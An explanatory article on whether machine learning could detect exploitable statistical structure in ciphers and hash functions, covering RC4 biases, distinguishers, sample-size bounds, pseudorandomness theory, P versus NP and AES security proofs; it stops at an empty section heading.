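# Could machine learning find exploitable statistical structure in hash functions and ciphers? The evidence so far and the history of RC4

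## What would it mean to find statistical structure in a cipher or a hash function?

Symmetric ciphers and hash functions protect most of the data that computers store and exchange. A symmetric cipher encrypts messages with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. A hash function is public, uses no key, and turns a message of any length into a short digest of fixed length. Both are short deterministic programs, but their designers want the output to look random to anyone who lacks the key or the message. Nobody has fully proved that the designs in use today achieve this, so confidence in them rests on partial proofs and many years of failed attacks.

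Some regularity may remain in the output of a cipher or hash function that people have overlooked and a machine might find. *A Survey on Machine Learning Applied to Symmetric Cryptanalysis* (Bellini, Hambitzer and Rossi, 2022) traces this idea to a 1991 talk in which the cryptographer Ronald Rivest compared the search for a cipher's secret to the search for the unknown weights of a neural network. Rivest had also designed RC4, a cipher in which researchers later found a series of biases, meaning that some output values or patterns occur more or less often than they would in random data. These discoveries mattered because RC4 was widely used. *On the Security of RC4 in TLS and WPA* (AlFardan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2013) cites a survey of 16 billion connections over TLS, the protocol behind secure web browsing, in which RC4 protected around half of the traffic.

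### Ciphers, hash functions and rounds

A block cipher, one of the two kinds of symmetric cipher, encrypts blocks of a fixed size, which is 128 bits in the widely used AES. Heninger's *Block Ciphers and Pseudo-Random Functions* defines it as a family of functions, one for each key, each of which is a reversible mapping from the set of possible blocks to itself. An observer without the key should be unable to tell the mapping it selects from a reversible mapping picked at random. Equal blocks still give equal outputs under the same key, which would reveal repetition in a long message, so real systems use the block cipher within a mode of operation. Counter mode, for instance, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and masks the message with the results.

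A stream cipher masks a message with a keystream, a sequence of bytes that it derives from its key. It combines the two by exclusive-or (XOR), which is bit-by-bit addition without carrying. If P is a message byte and Z is the keystream byte at the same position, the ciphertext byte is C = P ⊕ Z, and the receiver adds Z again to recover P. If the keystream were truly random and never reused, the ciphertext would reveal nothing about the message except its length, but the two parties would need a key as long as everything they send. A stream cipher instead stretches a short key, often one of 128 bits, so how well it hides the message depends on how hard its keystream is to distinguish from random bytes.

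A hash function turns a message into a digest, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256, a common hash function. Nobody should be able to find a message that produces a given digest, or two different messages that produce the same digest.

Most of these designs repeat a simple operation many times, with each repetition called a round. AES with a 128-bit key has 10 rounds, and SHA-256 has 64 for each block of the message. A single round leaves obvious traces of the input, and each further round makes them harder to detect. Researchers therefore start with reduced-round versions, which have fewer rounds than the standard requires, and work upwards. The security margin is the gap between the number of rounds that published attacks reach and the number in the full design. A report of structure in SHA-256 is hard to interpret without knowing how many rounds the tested version had.

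### Distinguishers and advantage

The weakest kind of success against a cipher is to notice that its output is not random. A distinguisher is a procedure that does this more often than guessing would. It receives data, either from the cipher under a random key or from a truly random source, and outputs "cipher" or "random". Its advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

Adv(D) = | Pr[D outputs "cipher" on real output] − Pr[D outputs "cipher" on random data] |

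A distinguisher that always outputs "cipher" has advantage 0, because it gives the same answer for both sources, and one that never errs has advantage 1. If the two sources are equally likely, a distinguisher that does better than chance and has advantage a is right with probability 1/2 + a/2.

RC4 provides a simple example. In *A Practical Attack on Broadcast RC4* (2001), Mantin and Shamir showed that the second keystream byte is zero with probability of about 2/256, compared with 1/256 for a random byte. A distinguisher can output "cipher" whenever that byte is zero. Its advantage is 2/256 − 1/256 = 1/256, or about 0.4 percent. That is small for a single keystream, but combining results from keystreams generated with different keys makes the distinguisher more reliable.

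The distinguisher has more freedom against a block cipher. *Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen, 2017) gives a definition for keyed functions that lets the distinguisher choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs. It may also run for much longer than the function takes. In cryptographers' formal theory, output is pseudorandom if no feasible computation achieves more than a negligible advantage.

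### What each attack gives an attacker

Plaintext recovery, which yields some or all of a secret message, is a stronger attack than distinguishing. Key recovery is stronger still, since whoever has the key can read everything the two parties encrypted with it. Bellini and colleagues order the aims of machine-learning attacks in a similar way. An attacker who can recover the key can simulate the cipher, and one who can simulate the cipher can identify its output. The reverse doesn't hold at either step, so a distinguisher alone provides no way to recover the key.

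Cryptographers nevertheless expect a cipher to resist even the weakest attack, which only distinguishes its output from random data. A "cipher" that ignored its key and passed messages through unchanged would resist key recovery perfectly yet hide nothing. If no feasible test can tell a cipher's output from random data, the stronger attacks have no detectable structure to exploit.

An attacker usually already knows which cipher is in use, so a distinguisher that only shows the traffic is not random adds nothing. Rose and Hawkes (2002), in *On the Applicability of Distinguishing Attacks Against Stream Ciphers*, went further and argued that the existence of such attacks has no bearing on security in practice. They were responding to NESSIE, a European project that was then evaluating ciphers. They wrote that no submitted symmetric cipher could pass its unpublished rules on distinguishing attacks,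 not even a block cipher in counter mode. Counter mode encrypts successive numbers, and a block cipher never maps two different numbers to the same block under the same key, whereas random 128-bit blocks would begin to repeat after roughly 2⁶⁴ of them. The missing repeats distinguish counter mode from random output, but only after more data than any ordinary connection carries, and even then they reveal very little about the message.

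That argument is too strong for systems that send the same secret repeatedly. Suppose a sender encrypts one message with RC4 under many different keys. XOR with a zero keystream byte leaves the message byte unchanged, so the second ciphertext byte equals the second message byte about twice as often as it equals any other value. An eavesdropper who collects enough copies can recover that message byte by taking the most frequent value, however long the keys are. Mantin and Shamir give the example of generals who send "attack" or "retreat" to each colleague under a separate key. An enemy who intercepts all the copies can tell which order they sent.

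Web browsers often encrypt the same secret many times under different keys. A browser attaches the same login cookie, at a predictable place, to every request it sends to a site, and a malicious page can make it send request after request. Each new session encrypts the cookie under a new key. Some email programs resend a password in the same way whenever the connection breaks. With 2²⁶ sessions (about 67 million), AlFardan and colleagues recovered each of the first 40 bytes of the protected data with a success rate above 50 percent. With 2³² sessions, the rate exceeded 96 percent for each of the first 220 bytes. They could exploit the cipher's statistical structure without learning a key because the same secret was encrypted repeatedly.

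### Structure in a function without a key

The distinguishing game is uninformative for a hash function. Anyone can run the function, so a player who sees a message and its digest can win by recomputing the digest. "Structure" must then mean something else, and researchers look for it in three places.

One kind of structure in a hash function is a correlation between input and output. If someone flips one bit of a random message, each bit of the digest should flip half of the time, and a digest bit that flips noticeably more or less often is evidence of a pattern. Differential cryptanalysis studies such patterns systematically, by measuring how a chosen difference between two inputs affects the difference between their outputs. An experimenter can also restore the distinguishing game by keeping the messages hidden and revealing only the digests, or pairs of digests from messages with a known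 difference. As with ciphers, such a correlation may be of no use to an attacker by itself.

A collision, meaning two different messages with the same digest, is useful to an attacker because digital signatures are computed from a document's digest. A signature on a harmless contract is therefore also valid for a harmful one that collides with it. Collisions must exist, because there are more messages than digests, and a random search will eventually find one. Among s messages there are about s²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ if the digest has n bits. A match therefore becomes likely once s reaches about 2^(n/2), which is called the birthday bound. For SHA-256 the bound is 2¹²⁸ computations, far out of reach. An attack that needs fewer computations than the bound has exploited structure in the hash function. The older SHA-1 has a 160-bit digest and a birthday bound of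 2⁸⁰, but cryptanalysts found a way to produce a collision with about 2⁶³ computations.

A preimage is a message that produces a digest fixed in advance. It is more useful to an attacker than a collision, where the attacker chooses both messages, because it can match a digest that someone else has made. Finding a preimage by trying inputs takes about 2ⁿ attempts for an n-bit digest, and any method that does clearly better must exploit structure in the function. An attacker who recovers a short password from its digest by trying likely passwords has exploited a weak password rather than a flaw in the function.

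Rogaway (2006) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that an efficient collision-finding program exists for any fixed hash function: it prints two colliding messages. People may be unable to write that program because they don't know the messages. The security of SHA-256 against collisions is therefore a claim about what people know how to do, now with the help of machines. A ciphertext distinguisher has to work whatever the secret key is, but a public hash function is the same for everyone, so one good idea or lucky find would apply to all its users.

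### How many samples a bias needs

A bias is useful only to someone who can distinguish it from noise. Mantin and Shamir give a rule for how much data this takes. Suppose that an event has probability p in random data and p(1 + q) in the cipher's output. Then q is the relative bias, and q = 1 means that the event happens twice as often in the cipher's output as in random data.

In t samples the event occurs about tp times if the data are random and about tp(1 + q) times if they come from the cipher. The two averages lie tpq apart. Chance makes either count wander by about √(tp), its standard deviation when p and q are small. The gap reaches one standard deviation when

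tpq ≥ √(tp), which is the same as t ≥ 1/(p q²).

A gap of one standard deviation is weak evidence. Getting a gap of c standard deviations takes c² times as many samples, so a tester who wants four standard deviations needs sixteen times the data. The rule gives the order of magnitude of the sample size, and the constant factor depends on the error rate the tester will accept.

For the second byte of RC4, p = 1/256 and q = 1, so the rule gives 1/(p q²) = 256 keystreams, each under a fresh key. The approximation is rough because q is not small, and Mantin and Shamir checked it by experiment. With 200 keystreams, they distinguished RC4 from random data with a success rate above 0.64. On average, 200 random streams contain 0.78 zeros at that position and 200 RC4 streams contain 1.56, so a modest success rate is to be expected. If both sources are equally likely, a success rate of 0.64 corresponds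 to an advantage of 0.28, compared with 0.004 for a single stream.

The other example is much fainter. Certain pairs of neighbouring bytes, such as two zeros, occur throughout the RC4 keystream with a probability that Vanhoef and Piessens (2015), in *All Your Biases Belong to Us*, list as 2⁻¹⁶(1 + 2⁻⁸) at most positions. Now p = 2⁻¹⁶ and q = 2⁻⁸, and the rule gives

1/(p q²) = 2¹⁶ × 2¹⁶ = 2³², or about 4.3 billion pairs.

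The event is 256 times rarer than a zero in the second byte, so detecting its bias takes 256 times as much data. The relative bias q is also 256 times smaller, and because the data needed grows as 1/q², this multiplies the requirement by another 65,536. Pooling several biases reduces the amount needed. According to Mantin and Shamir, an earlier test by Scott Fluhrer and David McGrew combined many biases of this size and needed about 1.6 billion output words.

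Because the number of samples needed to detect a bias grows with the inverse square of its size, structure could exist and go undetected. Detecting a relative bias of 2⁻⁴⁰ in a single output bit would take about 2⁸⁰ samples, more than anyone could collect.

Reading a message takes more data than the rule suggests. In 256 RC4 encryptions of the same message, the correct value of the second byte appears about twice among the ciphertexts and each of the 255 wrong values about once, but several wrong values will appear four or more times by chance. The eavesdropper has to pick one value out of 256, whereas a distinguisher only has to choose between two answers. In *On Data Complexity of Distinguishing Attacks vs. Message Recovery Attacks*, Paul and Ray (2015) found that the gap between the data needed for the two tasks can grow with the number of samples the distinguisher needs, rather than always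 being a constant factor as one might expect. They concluded that the amounts of data usually inferred for message recovery in RC4 were too low.

### Counting, training and reasoning

People have searched for biases in three ways. The most direct is to generate output under many keys, count how often each value occurs, and compare the counts with what chance would give. AlFardan and colleagues did this for every value at each of the first 256 positions of the RC4 keystream. Vanhoef and Piessens automated the comparison with statistical tests, which matters when there are millions of counts to check. A pair of bytes has 65,536 possible values, and six or seven would look biased by chance if each were tested at their threshold of one in 10,000. They therefore corrected for the number of tests. One of their datasets covered 2⁴⁵ keys and took 16 years of processor time, spread over about 80 desktop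 computers and three servers. By the sample-size rule, that much data can reveal relative biases in a byte pair down to roughly one part in 20,000.

Statistical tests can also miss a flaw because nobody thought to count the right thing. Before 2001, testers of RC4 typically tallied the byte values in a single keystream of billions of bytes. A flaw in the second byte occurs only once in such a stream, too rarely to show up in the tally. Mantin and Shamir point out that analysts had missed it despite studying the cipher internally for more than 13 years and publicly for more than six.

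Training a neural network automates part of the search for a distinguishing event, so the researcher doesn't have to specify one beforehand. The researcher labels samples "cipher" or "random", and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to fit the labels as well as it can. Fresh samples then show whether the network has learned anything general. The result is a neural distinguisher. For equal numbers of both kinds of sample, its advantage is twice its accuracy, minus one, so an accuracy of 50 percent means no advantage. Bellini and colleagues separate "black-box" work, in which the network gets no information about the cipher's design, from work in which networks strengthen an existing method such as differential cryptanalysis. In both kinds of work, a network may discover a better event to look for, but it cannot detect a given event from less data than the event requires. Confirming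 an accuracy of 50.1 percent at even one standard deviation takes about 250,000 test samples.

Analysts can find statistical structure without samples by reasoning about the design. Mantin and Shamir traced the first two steps of RC4 and saw that a certain arrangement of its internal table, which arises for about one key in 256, always makes the second output byte zero. The other keys also give zero about one time in 256, so zero appears about twice as often as it would by chance. An argument like this can establish a bias far too faint to detect by counting, and show what causes it. But it depends on its assumptions. Mantin and Shamir assumed that the key leaves the table in a perfectly random order, which is not quite true of RC4, so they also tested the result by experiment.

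## What can be proved about pseudorandomness, and what can only be tested?

Finding one bias is enough to prove that a cipher has one, and Mantin and Shamir did this for RC4. Proving that a cipher has no usable bias is far harder, because the proof must cover every feasible test, including tests nobody has invented yet. Theorists can show that some forms of the claim that no usable bias exists follow from others, and designers can show that particular attacks fail.

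### The formal definitions

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient, deterministic program G that stretches a random seed of n bits into a longer string of m bits. For every efficient distinguisher D, the advantage

| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] |

must be negligible. Here s is a random seed, u is a random string of m bits, and 1 stands for the answer "cipher". A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n, and an advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n. A stream cipher is the practical counterpart of a generator, with the key as its seed and the keystream as its output.

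Without the restriction to efficient distinguishers, no generator could meet the definition. G has at most 2ⁿ different outputs, one for each seed, while there are 2ᵐ strings of m bits. A distinguisher with unlimited time could try every seed and answer "cipher" whenever one of them produces the string it was given. With a 128-bit key and 256 bits of keystream, it would wrongly answer "cipher" for a random string with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

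For a pseudorandom function, the distinguisher receives answers to its own questions instead of a string. A secret random key k selects one function Fₖ from a family. The distinguisher submits inputs and sees outputs, which come either from Fₖ or from a function R that someone has picked at random from all functions with the same input and output lengths. The family is pseudorandom if the advantage

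| Pr[D with access to Fₖ outputs 1] − Pr[D with access to R outputs 1] |

is negligible for every efficient D. Nobody could write down R for 128-bit inputs, since its table would have 2¹²⁸ rows, but the distinguisher only sees the rows it asks for.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1984 that any pseudorandom generator yields a pseudorandom function. Their construction uses a generator that doubles the length of its seed. To compute Fₖ(x), the generator runs once for each bit of x, starting with k as the seed. If the bit is 0, the left half of the output becomes the next seed, and if it is 1, the right half does. The half kept after the last bit is Fₖ(x). Luby and Rackoff later used pseudorandom functions to build a block cipher with only a few rounds.

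These definitions describe what happens as n grows, but AES-128 has one key length and one block length. For real ciphers, cryptographers therefore use a concrete version, which requires that no program running for at most T steps has an advantage above ε. Trying T keys at random gives an advantage of about T/2¹²⁸. Cryptographers usually claim that no known method does much better against AES-128.

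### Predicting the next bit

Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator is pseudorandom exactly when it is unpredictable, meaning that no efficient program that sees the beginning of its output can guess the next bit with a probability noticeably above 1/2. A generator that passes every efficient next-bit test therefore passes all other efficient tests too.

A predictor is easy to turn into a distinguisher. The distinguisher runs the predictor on the first i − 1 bits of a string and answers "cipher" if the guess for bit i is correct. On random data the guess is correct half of the time, so the distinguisher's advantage equals the predictor's gain over chance.

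The other direction uses a chain of mixed strings. Let Hᵢ be a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are random, so that H₀ is entirely random and Hₘ is the generator's full output. Suppose the probability that D outputs "cipher" is ε higher on Hₘ than on H₀. The changes in this probability over the m steps from H₀ to Hₘ add up to ε, so at least one step contributes ε/m or more. The strings on either side of that step, Hᵢ₋₁ and Hᵢ, differ only in how bit i is produced: it is random in Hᵢ₋₁ and comes from the generator in Hᵢ.

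To use this, a predictor for bit i takes the first i − 1 real bits, adds a random guess for bit i, fills the rest with random bits and runs D on the result. If D outputs "cipher", the predictor keeps its guess. Otherwise, it flips the guess. The final guess is correct with probability at least 1/2 + ε/m.

RC4's second byte illustrates the connection. It is zero about twice as often as it should be, so when its first seven bits are zero, the eighth is zero about two times in three. This predictor is much better than the theorem guarantees, since the guaranteed advantage, ε/m, is only about four in a billion for a distinguishing advantage of 1/256 on a million bits of keystream.

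Developers train language models to predict the next item in a sequence, and by Yao's theorem this task is in principle as demanding as any other test of randomness. If some efficient test can tell a keystream from random bits, an efficient predictor exists too. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find that predictor.

### Building randomness from one-way functions

Nobody can yet prove that pseudorandom generators exist, so theorists have looked for the weakest assumption that would guarantee that they do. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An efficient program given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved that any one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator, in a paper whose final version appeared in 1999.

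The idea is easier to see when f is a permutation, so that every output has exactly one input. If x is random, f(x) is also random, but x is hard to find from f(x). Goldreich and Levin had shown in 1989 how to extract one unpredictable bit from this. They take a random string r as long as x, and let b be the parity of the bits of x at the positions where r has a 1. Anyone who could predict b from f(x) and r noticeably better than chance could also recover x. The string made of f(x), r and b therefore looks random, and it is one bit longer than x and r together. Repeating the process gives as many bits as required.

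A general one-way function f may send many inputs to the same output, which makes f(x) unevenly distributed and easy to tell from random. Håstad and colleagues evaluated f on many independent inputs and used random hash functions to condense the results into strings that look uniform.

The converse is much simpler to prove. A pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed is a one-way function, because anyone who could find a seed for a given output could tell the generator's outputs from random strings. Together with the construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, this means that one-way functions, pseudorandom generators and pseudorandom functions either all exist or none do.

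The theorem doesn't support AES or RC4, since neither uses such a construction. Designers don't build ciphers this way because the seed must be far longer than the input of f, and the cipher would be too slow. The theorem is still a good reason to think that pseudorandomness is possible, if one believes that some function is hard to reverse.

### Why a full proof would settle P versus NP

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Whether the two are equal is the best-known open question in computer science. A proof that any pseudorandom generator exists would answer it.

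1. Take a generator G that stretches n bits to 2n bits, and consider the question "Is there a seed s with G(s) = y?"
2. This question is in NP, because anyone who has a suitable seed can run G and check it.
3. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm answers the question for every y. Use that algorithm as a distinguisher that outputs "cipher" when the answer is yes.
4. On real output the answer is always yes. On a random string of 2n bits it is yes with probability at most 2ⁿ/2²ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ, since G has at most 2ⁿ outputs.
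5. The distinguisher's advantage is at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so G is not pseudorandom.

If P = NP, then no pseudorandom generator exists, so a proof that one exists would also prove P ≠ NP. If P = NP, an attacker with some known messages and their ciphertexts could also recover a matching key efficiently, by checking whether such a key begins with 0, then finding the second bit the same way, and so on until the key is complete.

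The link to P versus NP is weaker for AES-128 alone, because P versus NP concerns growing input sizes and AES-128 has a fixed one. A proof that no program can distinguish AES-128 from a random permutation in fewer than, say, 2¹⁰⁰ steps would not formally settle P versus NP. But it would have to rule out every program that runs within that limit, which is the same kind of difficulty.

Pseudorandomness is also an obstacle to some attempts to prove P ≠ NP. Many proofs that small circuits cannot compute a certain function rely on a property that most random functions have and that no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof "natural" if one can also check the property efficiently from a function's table of values. They pointed out in 1994 that such a property distinguishes random functions from pseudorandom ones. If strong enough pseudorandom functions exist,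 then no natural proof can show that hard problems lack small circuits.

### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

A proof of P ≠ NP would still leave open whether secure ciphers exist. P ≠ NP is necessary but not sufficient for cryptography that relies on hard problems, as Aaronson (2026) explains in a comic dialogue in *Every call*.

P ≠ NP concerns the worst case. It means that every efficient algorithm for certain problems fails on some inputs, and those inputs could be rare. A cipher must be hard to break for almost every key, since users pick their keys at random. Even a problem that is hard on most inputs may be useless for encryption, because the user must be able to create a hard instance together with its solution, by choosing a key and then computing the ciphertext. If nobody can efficiently generate hard instances with their solutions, one-way functions do not exist.

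In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that fit these distinctions. In Algorithmica, P = NP or something nearly as strong holds. In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. In Pessiland, hard problems are common, but nobody can generate them along with their solutions. Minicrypt has one-way functions and therefore symmetric ciphers, and Cryptomania has public-key encryption as well. P ≠ NP rules out only Algorithmica, but ciphers need Minicrypt or Cryptomania.

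Lance Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P = NP might be true but the algorithm too slow to use. Conversely, P ≠ NP might be true while solvers and neural networks still handle the problems people care about well. A lower bound that exceeds every polynomial can still be small at the sizes cryptographers use, and an attacker needs only one cipher to be weak at one key length.

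### Where P versus NP stood in December 2026

P versus NP was still open when Fortnow published that post on December 3, 2026, but in the previous two months AI systems had settled several questions that complexity theorists had considered out of reach.

The closest of these is an algebraic version of the problem, VP versus VNP, which concerns computations that only add and multiply. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that the two classes differ. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs algebraic circuits of size 2 to the power Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than any polynomial. The permanent is a sum of products similar to the determinant but without the minus signs. The result also illustrates how such a bound can be of little use at practical sizes. If the hidden constant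 is 1 and the logarithm has base 2, the bound is only about 11,000 at n = 128.

Fortnow explains that the result does not carry over to ordinary computation because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than programs that work on bits. A randomised algorithm can quickly check whether an algebraic circuit of the relevant kind computes anything other than zero, while the corresponding question for very simple logical circuits is as hard as any problem in NP. A proof about algebraic circuits therefore may not apply to attacks on a cipher, which can use any operation a computer has.

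Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists a full derandomisation of randomised logarithmic space among the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. It means that if a randomised algorithm with very little memory can solve a problem with a small chance of error, a deterministic algorithm with very little memory can solve it too. Theorists had already built generators that provably fool all tests with small memory, without any unproved assumption. Such proofs are possible because the tests have so little memory, a limit that does not apply to a cryptanalyst with a computer. Fortnow wrote that none of the October results brought a solution to P versus NP any closer.

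Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP might be proved. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails and nobody has a good approach to that. A reader replied under his post that the Kepler conjecture had once looked hopeless for a similar reason, because a proof had to rule out every possible way of packing spheres. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* on November 25 that he felt a proof "is not far". OpenAI had just shown that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which rules out every algorithm with a smaller exponent, and Aaronson had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. His argument about the pace of progress is the stronger one, but even if he is right, a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that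 AES is secure.

Hardness assumptions can also turn out to be false, as one did in the same two months. The exponential-time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula with three variables per clause, takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Researchers had derived many results from it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted it in October with an algorithm whose running time has the exponent O(n log log n/√(log n)) instead of cn.

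That algorithm does not threaten ciphers. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is true of AES-128, where a formula for one encryption needs variables for the intermediate values as well as the 128 key bits. A direct translation has well over a thousand variables, and even with a considerable saving in an exponent of that size, the algorithm would be slower than trying all the keys.

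The refutation matters more for what it suggests about evidence. A few days later, Gasarch published an old note on why people believed several such conjectures, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One reason he gave for believing P ≠ NP was that many people had tried and failed to find a fast algorithm, which he called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". He found it more compelling that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. AES has plenty of the first kind of support but none of the second, because no theorem shows that an efficient attack on AES would break anything else.

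### Proofs that assume an ideal core

Designers can nevertheless prove a good deal about the way a system uses its cipher. Counter mode, which encrypts successive numbers to make a keystream, has one of the simplest proofs. Replace AES under its secret key with a permutation picked at random. If an attacker's success changes noticeably, the attacker has distinguished AES from a random permutation, so under the assumption that AES is pseudorandom the change must be small. What remains is the absence of repeated blocks. For q blocks of keystream the result is

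Adv(counter mode) ≤ Adv(AES) + q(q − 1)/2¹²⁹.

After 2⁴⁰ blocks, or about 18 terabytes, the second term is roughly 2⁻⁴⁹. The proof thus reduces the security of the whole system to a single number, Adv(AES), which it does not bound. It also holds only if the sender never uses the same counter value twice under one key.

Similar theorems exist for hash functions. SHA-256 splits a message into blocks and feeds each block, along with the result so far, into a compression function. Merkle and Damgård independently proved in 1989 that, with suitable padding, any collision in a hash function of this type yields a collision in its compression function. Cryptanalysts still have to test whether SHA-256's compression function resists collisions, because the theorem doesn't cover that.

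SHA-3, a newer standard, uses a sponge construction. Its 1,600-bit state has an outer part, used for input and output, and a hidden part called the capacity. SHA-3 XORs a message block into the outer part, scrambles the whole state with a fixed permutation, and repeats this for each block. It then reads the digest from the outer part. Bertoni, Daemen, Peeters and Van Assche proved in 2008 that if the permutation is random, an attacker needs about 2^(c/2) evaluations of it to tell a sponge with a capacity of c bits from an ideal hash function. For the 256-bit version of SHA-3, c is 512, so the bound is about 2^256 evaluations.

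This theorem assumes a random permutation, whereas the proof for counter mode assumes only that AES with a secret key is pseudorandom, which may well be true. The permutation in SHA-3 is a public program of 24 rounds, so it isn't random. In 1998, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with an ideal hash function but insecure with every real one. Their schemes are artificial, and no one has found a comparable failure in a sponge. The theorem rules out attacks that would work against any permutation, so an attacker has to exploit the particular one in SHA-3, as a machine looking for statistical structure would.

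### What designers can prove about AES itself

The strongest results about the internal structure of AES concern differential cryptanalysis. AES arranges its 128-bit block as a square of 16 bytes. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, shifts the rows, mixes the four bytes within each column, and adds a round key. The last round omits the mixing.

When two inputs with a chosen difference go through the cipher, the S-box is the only step whose effect on the difference is uncertain, and only if the S-box's own two inputs differ. Such an S-box is called active. An active S-box produces any given output difference with probability at most 4/256 = 2⁻⁶. A path of the difference through all the steps is called a trail, and each active S-box reduces the trail's probability by a factor of at least 2⁶.

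Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES, used a method that they called the wide-trail strategy to force many S-boxes to be active. Their column mixing guarantees that if a column contains any difference, at least five of its eight bytes before and after the mixing are nonzero. A trail therefore has at least 5 active S-boxes over any two rounds. The row shifts spread each column over all the others, which raises the minimum to 5 × 5 = 25 over four rounds. A single four-round trail thus has probability at most

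(2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰.

There are only 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so an attacker who used all of them would still not expect a single pair to follow the trail.

The bound has three gaps. First, it covers only single trails, but an attacker needs to know only the differences at the start and the end, and many trails may connect them, so their probabilities add up. Keliher and Sui closed much of this gap in 2007 with a bound of about 2⁻¹¹³ for all the trails together, averaged over keys. Second, both bounds are calculated for independent, random round keys, whereas AES derives all its round keys from one key. Third, and most seriously, the bound covers only attacks that follow the difference between two inputs through the cipher.

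Shortened versions of AES that the trail bound appears to protect still have detectable structure. If someone encrypts a suitable set of 2³² inputs with four-round AES, the XOR of all the outputs is always zero, which would almost never happen with a random permutation. In 2017, 16 years after AES became a standard, Grassi, Rechberger and Rønjom found a regularity in five rounds as well. For certain sets of 2³² inputs, the number of output pairs that agree in a particular way is always a multiple of eight. Neither property extends to the full ten rounds.

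Results on t-wise independence cover a broader class of tests. A cipher is t-wise independent if its outputs on any t different inputs have the same joint distribution, over the choice of key, as those of a random permutation. Pairwise independence (t = 2) would rule out every test based on the outputs of two fixed inputs, including all differential attacks that compare one pair at a time, whatever trails they use.

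Liu, Tessaro and Vaikuntanathan proved in 2021 that AES with independent round keys comes close to pairwise independence, but their proof required more than 9,000 rounds. In 2023, they and Pelecanos cut this to 192 for a variant of AES with most of the mixing removed. They needed only seven rounds if the S-boxes are random and secret, but the S-boxes in AES are fixed and public.

Independent round keys are essential here because a 128-bit key selects at most 2¹²⁸ functions, while two output blocks can take almost 2²⁵⁶ values. The real AES-128 therefore cannot be close to pairwise independent in this strict sense. Independence for small t also gives limited protection. For example, the function ax + b, computed in a finite field with secret a (not zero) and b, is perfectly pairwise independent, but anyone who knows two inputs and their outputs can solve for a and b and compute every other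 output.

### Statistical test batteries

When people can't prove that a generator is pseudorandom, they run statistical tests on its output. A test battery is a set of programs that each compute a statistic of a long output, such as the number of ones or the lengths of runs of equal bits, and compare it with what random data would give. The result is a p-value, the probability that random data would deviate at least as much. The US standards agency NIST published one widely used battery, SP 800-22, in 2001, and its 2010 revision contains 15 tests. TestU01, which L'Ecuyer and Simard released in 2007, is more demanding. Its largest set, BigCrush, has 106 tests and uses about 2³⁸ numbers.

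A single p-value below 0.01 doesn't prove that a generator is flawed, because random data produce one in about 1% of tests. NIST therefore recommends running each test on many sequences. With 1,000 sequences and a threshold of 0.01, about 990 should pass, and fewer than 981 passes suggests a flaw. L'Ecuyer and Simard count a result as a clear failure only if the p-value is within 10⁻¹⁰ of 0 or 1. If a failure of that size recurs with fresh keys, the generator is not pseudorandom, because the test is an efficient distinguisher with a noticeable advantage.

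A pass shows only that these tests found nothing in this much data. By the sample-size rule, even a test on 2³⁸ numbers cannot detect a relative bias much below 2⁻¹⁹ in one fixed bit of each number. Similarly, a neural distinguisher that succeeds on fresh data shows that the cipher has structure, but if it fails, another network or another statistic might still succeed.

The Mersenne Twister, which Matsumoto and Nishimura published in 1998 and Python uses for its ordinary random numbers, does very well in such batteries. It failed only two of the tests in BigCrush in L'Ecuyer and Simard's results. It repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps, and its outputs are spread almost perfectly evenly. Yet it is completely predictable, and its designers never intended it for encryption. Its state consists of 624 words of 32 bits, and each output is a reversible scrambling of one of them. Anyone who sees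 624 outputs in a row can undo the scrambling, reconstruct the state and compute every later number.

Both failed tests measure linear complexity, the length of the shortest rule that produces each bit as the XOR of certain earlier bits. For a random sequence, that length is about half the number of bits. For the Mersenne Twister, it never exceeds 19,937, because every output bit is an XOR of bits of the state, so the difference appears only after about 40,000 bits. SP 800-22 also contains a linear complexity test, but NIST recommends applying it to blocks of 500 to 5,000 bits, which are too short to show the flaw.

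A battery cannot detect a guessable key either. AES in counter mode would pass with a key of 128 zeros, although anyone who guessed the key could predict the whole output. Markku-Juhani Saarinen argued in 2022 that NIST should withdraw SP 800-22, because very weak generators pass it and their makers then present this as evidence of security. That year NIST decided to revise the document and announced that the new version would reject its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators.

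## Which biases were found in RC4, and why do they exist?

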